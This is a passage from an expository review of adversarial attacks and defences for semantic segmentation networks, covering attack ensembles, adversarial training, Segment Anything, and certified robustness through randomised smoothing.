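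They also tried attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of the labels wrong. On one ordinary network and a randomly chosen image, the ALMAProx attack did this without changing any pixel value by more than 0.0011, about a quarter of a brightness level. On DDC-AT it often failed to reach 99%, while DAG, the simpler attack from 2017, did better. An evaluator who used only the attack that works best on ordinary networks would have missed this weakness in DDC-AT.

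### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Croce and colleagues combined three of their losses into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA): the Jensen–Shannon loss, masked cross-entropy, and masked cross-entropy with class weights. Each attack runs for 300 steps. Changes may be up to twice the permitted size for the first 90 steps and up to 1.5 times that size for the next 90, but must stay within the limit for the last 120.

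For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, the best attack for one image depends on the attacks chosen for the others, so SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall mIoU. The mIoU usually stops falling after five to ten rounds, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best combination.

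Without an attack, the DDC-AT version of PSPNet has 92.8% accuracy and 76.0% mIoU on PASCAL VOC. With changes of 2/255, SEA reduced these to 0.2% and 0.1%. A 300-step SegPGD run by Croce and colleagues left only 3.9% and 2.2%, although they say that SegPGD still indicates robustness at this size. For this network, running any segmentation attack long enough mattered more than the choice of ensemble.

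SEA made a larger difference on Croce and colleagues' own robust UPerNet. At a perturbation limit of 12/255, SegPGD reduced accuracy to 45.3% and mIoU to 15.8%, while SEA reduced them to 28.1% and 5.5%. Much of that gap came from SEA's better optimiser. SEA includes no black-box attack, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients.

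### Ten attacks, and small objects that vanish

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on 22 defended networks and kept the most damaging result for each image. The attacks included an earlier version of SEA with four losses, two of their own that use the Adam optimiser, and several minimum-perturbation attacks. They also tested Gu and colleagues' method of training on images attacked with SegPGD. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255 for their best PSPNet on PASCAL VOC but had not released the network, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own copies. The table gives PSPNet's scores without an attack and under all ten attacks at 8/255.

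| Training | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 91.4% / 0.0% | 67.5% / 0.0% | 92.8% / 0.0% | 63.9% / 0.0% |
| PGD, half attacked | 91.2% / 0.5% | 66.7% / 0.1% | 92.5% / 0.0% | 61.9% / 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 88.2% / 0.2% | 51.6% / 0.0% | 91.8% / 0.0% | 59.7% / 0.0% |
| PGD, all attacked | 79.3% / 39.3% | 24.3% / 5.4% | 83.8% / 51.5% | 32.7% / 16.4% |
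| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.1% / 46.2% | 23.3% / 5.9% | 83.3% / 69.8% | 31.2% / 20.3% |

Plain cross-entropy loss with 200 steps of Adam was enough to defeat the half-attacked networks. In the same tests on DeepLabv3 for Cityscapes, this was one of seven attacks, out of ten, that each reduced the networks' mIoU, averaged over images, to less than 3%.

The accuracies of the fully attacked networks on PASCAL VOC are less impressive than they look, because 74% of the pixels are background. Under attack, the SegPGD network labelled only 9.1% of the object pixels correctly, so objects account for roughly 2 of the 46 percentage points of its accuracy. A program that labelled every pixel "background" would have a robust accuracy of 74% and an mIoU of about 3.5%.

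The networks of Croce and colleagues held up much better, and the original claim of robustness survived a wider test by Halmosi and colleagues. For the larger of two UPerNets, Croce and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% and an mIoU of 36.4%. Halmosi and colleagues measured 70.6% and 32.7% under the ten attacks, and part of the difference may come from how they resized the images.

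Halmosi and colleagues nevertheless call these networks vulnerable, because their mIoU is lower when it is averaged over images instead of computed once for the whole dataset. Under attack, the smaller UPerNet's per-image average falls from 74.1% to 13.2%, while its dataset score is 32.8%. They attribute the gap to a size bias, in which the network still segments large objects but misses small ones. For example, if one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels, another contains a bird of 100, and the attack erases only the second, the bird class keeps an IoU of 99% over the dataset but averages 50% over the two images.

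Their pictures of small birds disappearing support this explanation, but stray labels may also contribute to the drop. In their formula, a class that isn't in the image gets an IoU of zero if even one pixel is given its label. An image whose bird and background are segmented perfectly, except for one pixel from each of three other classes, would score about 40%. Reporting the IoU of small and large objects separately would show how much of the drop comes from size.

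### Why the training failed and what fixed it

Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on half-attacked batches causes gradient masking, though they call this explanation speculative. Training only on attacked images removes much of the suspected masking but is not enough by itself. Croce and colleagues trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T encoder only on attacked images and varied the number of attack steps, the length of training, and the encoder's starting weights. The table gives accuracy, then mIoU, on PASCAL VOC under SEA. All the training attacks used a limit of 4/255.

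| Starting encoder | Steps | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% / 77.4% | 2.6% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% / 76.3% | 86.5% / 59.6% | 44.1% / 16.6% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% / 75.9% | 86.7% / 60.8% | 50.2% / 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% / 73.1% | 86.7% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 28.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% / 75.5% | 88.6% / 64.8% | 71.5% / 35.1% |
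| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% |

With two steps, 50 epochs and an ordinary encoder, the training failed completely. More steps, longer training and a robust encoder each fixed the problem. Croce and colleagues took the robust encoder from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, and they call this method PIR-AT.

Starting from a robust classifier's encoder gives about the same robustness in 50 epochs as an ordinary start gives in 300, hence the claim of up to six times less training. On ADE20K the reduction was about four times. Neither figure includes training the robust classifier, which other researchers had already done. Using more attack steps lengthens training, since training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. Going from two steps to five therefore doubles the time per epoch.

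The loss of clean accuracy varies widely. On PASCAL VOC, the UPerNet's mIoU without an attack was 77.2% with ordinary training and 75.2% with PIR-AT. On ADE20K, the robust UPerNet scored 31.7%, compared with 36.4% for a version whose adversarial training had failed. The three PSPNets that Halmosi and Jelasity trained only on attacked images lost 17 to 32 points on Cityscapes. Part of the improvement probably comes from the newer encoder, because a PSPNet with an older ResNet-50 encoder reached only 68.9% without an attack and 11.2% at 8/255, even with PIR-AT.

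Croce and colleagues also tried their attack losses in training and found no benefit over cross-entropy. The Jensen–Shannon loss gives very little weight to pixels that the network confidently misclassifies. This is useful in an attack, which has already succeeded on those pixels, but bad for training because the network still has to learn their labels.

### Newer claims, older tests

Some later papers still rely on short attacks. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner combined one network for city streets and one for highways, using a third to weight their outputs. Under ten steps of PGD with changes of up to 0.05, the best combination had an mIoU of 2.78% and a single network had 1.04%, so neither is usefully robust.

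A universal perturbation of the same size left that combination with 1.10%, below the single network's 3.60%. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every image can also use the universal one each time, so the ten-step attack had missed stronger perturbations. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the combinations are more robust in most cases, but their best one is less robust than the single network under the universal attack.

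Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, propose a new attack for training, EroSeg, and call the training EroSeg-AT. The attack starts with correctly labelled pixels in which the network has low confidence and gradually includes more confident ones. The confidence threshold at step t is

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1 - 0.8)\,e^{-0.8t}$$

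which gives 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 for the first three steps. The idea is that changing the uncertain pixels removes context that the network would otherwise use to correct their neighbours. The loss also gives object pixels more than twice the weight of background pixels.

DeepLabv3 trained with EroSeg-AT, using seven attack steps, reached an mIoU of 71.49% on PASCAL VOC without an attack, compared with 76.23% after ordinary training. Its mIoU was 39.88% under ten steps of PGD and 26.59% under 20. The best competing method reached 39.06% and 26.01%, so EroSeg-AT improved robustness by less than one point, although it also reduced clean mIoU by about two points less.

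The 13-point drop between 10 and 20 steps suggests that a longer attack would lower the score much further. Song and colleagues also train on a mixture of clean and attacked images, as did the earlier methods that collapsed. This doesn't prove that their networks would collapse too, but 20-step PGD can't rule it out. DDC-AT kept 28.7% on Cityscapes in a six-step test before CIRA+ reduced it to 0.5%. SEA and a feature attack would test EroSeg-AT much better.

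The evidence on transformers has a similar problem. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that the transformer SegFormer resists attacks better than the convolutional DeepLabV3+. After training on images with altered textures, SegFormer dropped to about 80% of its normal accuracy under an untargeted attack and stayed there as the perturbation grew. This plateau is suspicious because a large enough perturbation can replace the whole image. The attack may have stopped making progress, in which case the plateau is not evidence that the network is robust.

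Croce and colleagues ran a stronger test, using SEA to attack two ADE20K networks trained with PIR-AT. At 4/255, Segmenter, a transformer, kept an mIoU of 14.9%, compared with 17.2% for the convolutional UPerNet. At 8/255, Segmenter did slightly better, with 5.4% compared with 4.9%. Two networks can't settle whether transformers are more robust, but the results show no sign of a large advantage.

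### Segment Anything

Tests of promptable models have shown the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues adapted DarkSAM, an attack on the original Segment Anything Model, to SAM3, the model's mask average precision was 59.52, compared with 59.43 without an attack. SAM3 would have seemed robust if tested only with DarkSAM, but a universal perturbation designed for SAM3 severely degraded its performance. That perturbation also worked on SAM3.1 and on video without further optimization.

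Wang and colleagues report that simple defences recovered little. They tried combining the answers to several prompts, retraining a small part of the model's output layers, and filtering the results over time. These defences act after the image encoder and leave it unchanged. Their small effect isn't surprising, since disturbing the encoder's features contributed most to the attack.

*Robust SAM* (2025) adapts the model itself, using singular value decomposition (which splits a matrix into separate directions and the strength of each) to limit the adaptation to a few parameters. The paper reports better robustness with preserved performance on clean images, and introduces an attack that works across different kinds of prompts. Tuning a few parameters takes much less computation than full adversarial training of such a large model. But DDC-AT also kept its clean accuracy, so this defence needs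 testing with long attacks made specifically against the tuned model before anyone relies on it.

### Certified labels and the option to abstain

Randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation up to a given Euclidean length will change a label. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes a vote. The certificate from hidden pixels is similar, but hides most of the image instead of adding noise. Marc Fischer, Baader and Vechev adapted randomised smoothing to segmentation in 2021, with a separate vote for every pixel.

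Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a pixel gets its most common label on a noisy copy. No perturbation of L2 length r can reduce that probability below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds one half, which holds for any r below σΦ⁻¹(p).

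A guarantee for the whole label map would be only as strong as its least certain pixel. At the edge of an object, the vote may be split almost evenly, so the guaranteed size would be close to zero. The defender therefore sets a threshold τ above one half and abstains on every pixel whose top label doesn't clearly exceed it. All the remaining pixels then share the guarantee

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

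With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.17. An attacker may still be able to turn a certified label into an abstention. If a label wins 90% of the votes, a perturbation of length 0.17 could reduce its share to about 73%. That is still a majority, so no other label can win, but it is below the 75% threshold.

The defender has only a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate could be wrong by chance. An error rate of 0.1% per pixel would allow about 500 false certificates in a street scene with 524,288 labels. The defender can keep the chance of any false certificate in the scene to 0.1% by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of pixels. Each pixel then needs at least 70 unanimous votes to pass the 75% threshold, compared with 25 if only one pixel were being certified.

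The guarantee also covers much smaller changes than the attacks use. It allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.17. Spread equally over all 1.6 million colour values of such a street scene, that is only 0.034 of a brightness level per value, compared with 8 levels in the usual tests. If only one pixel changes, each of its colour channels can shift by about 25 levels. Turning a black pixel white has a length of 1.73, which is far outside the guarantee.

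Abstentions need their own score because a defense that abstains on every pixel never returns a wrong label. Even a defense that abstains only at object edges may miss a distant pedestrian, whose pixels lie almost entirely on edges. A useful report would give, for each class, the share of pixels with a correct, certified label and the share of abstentions.
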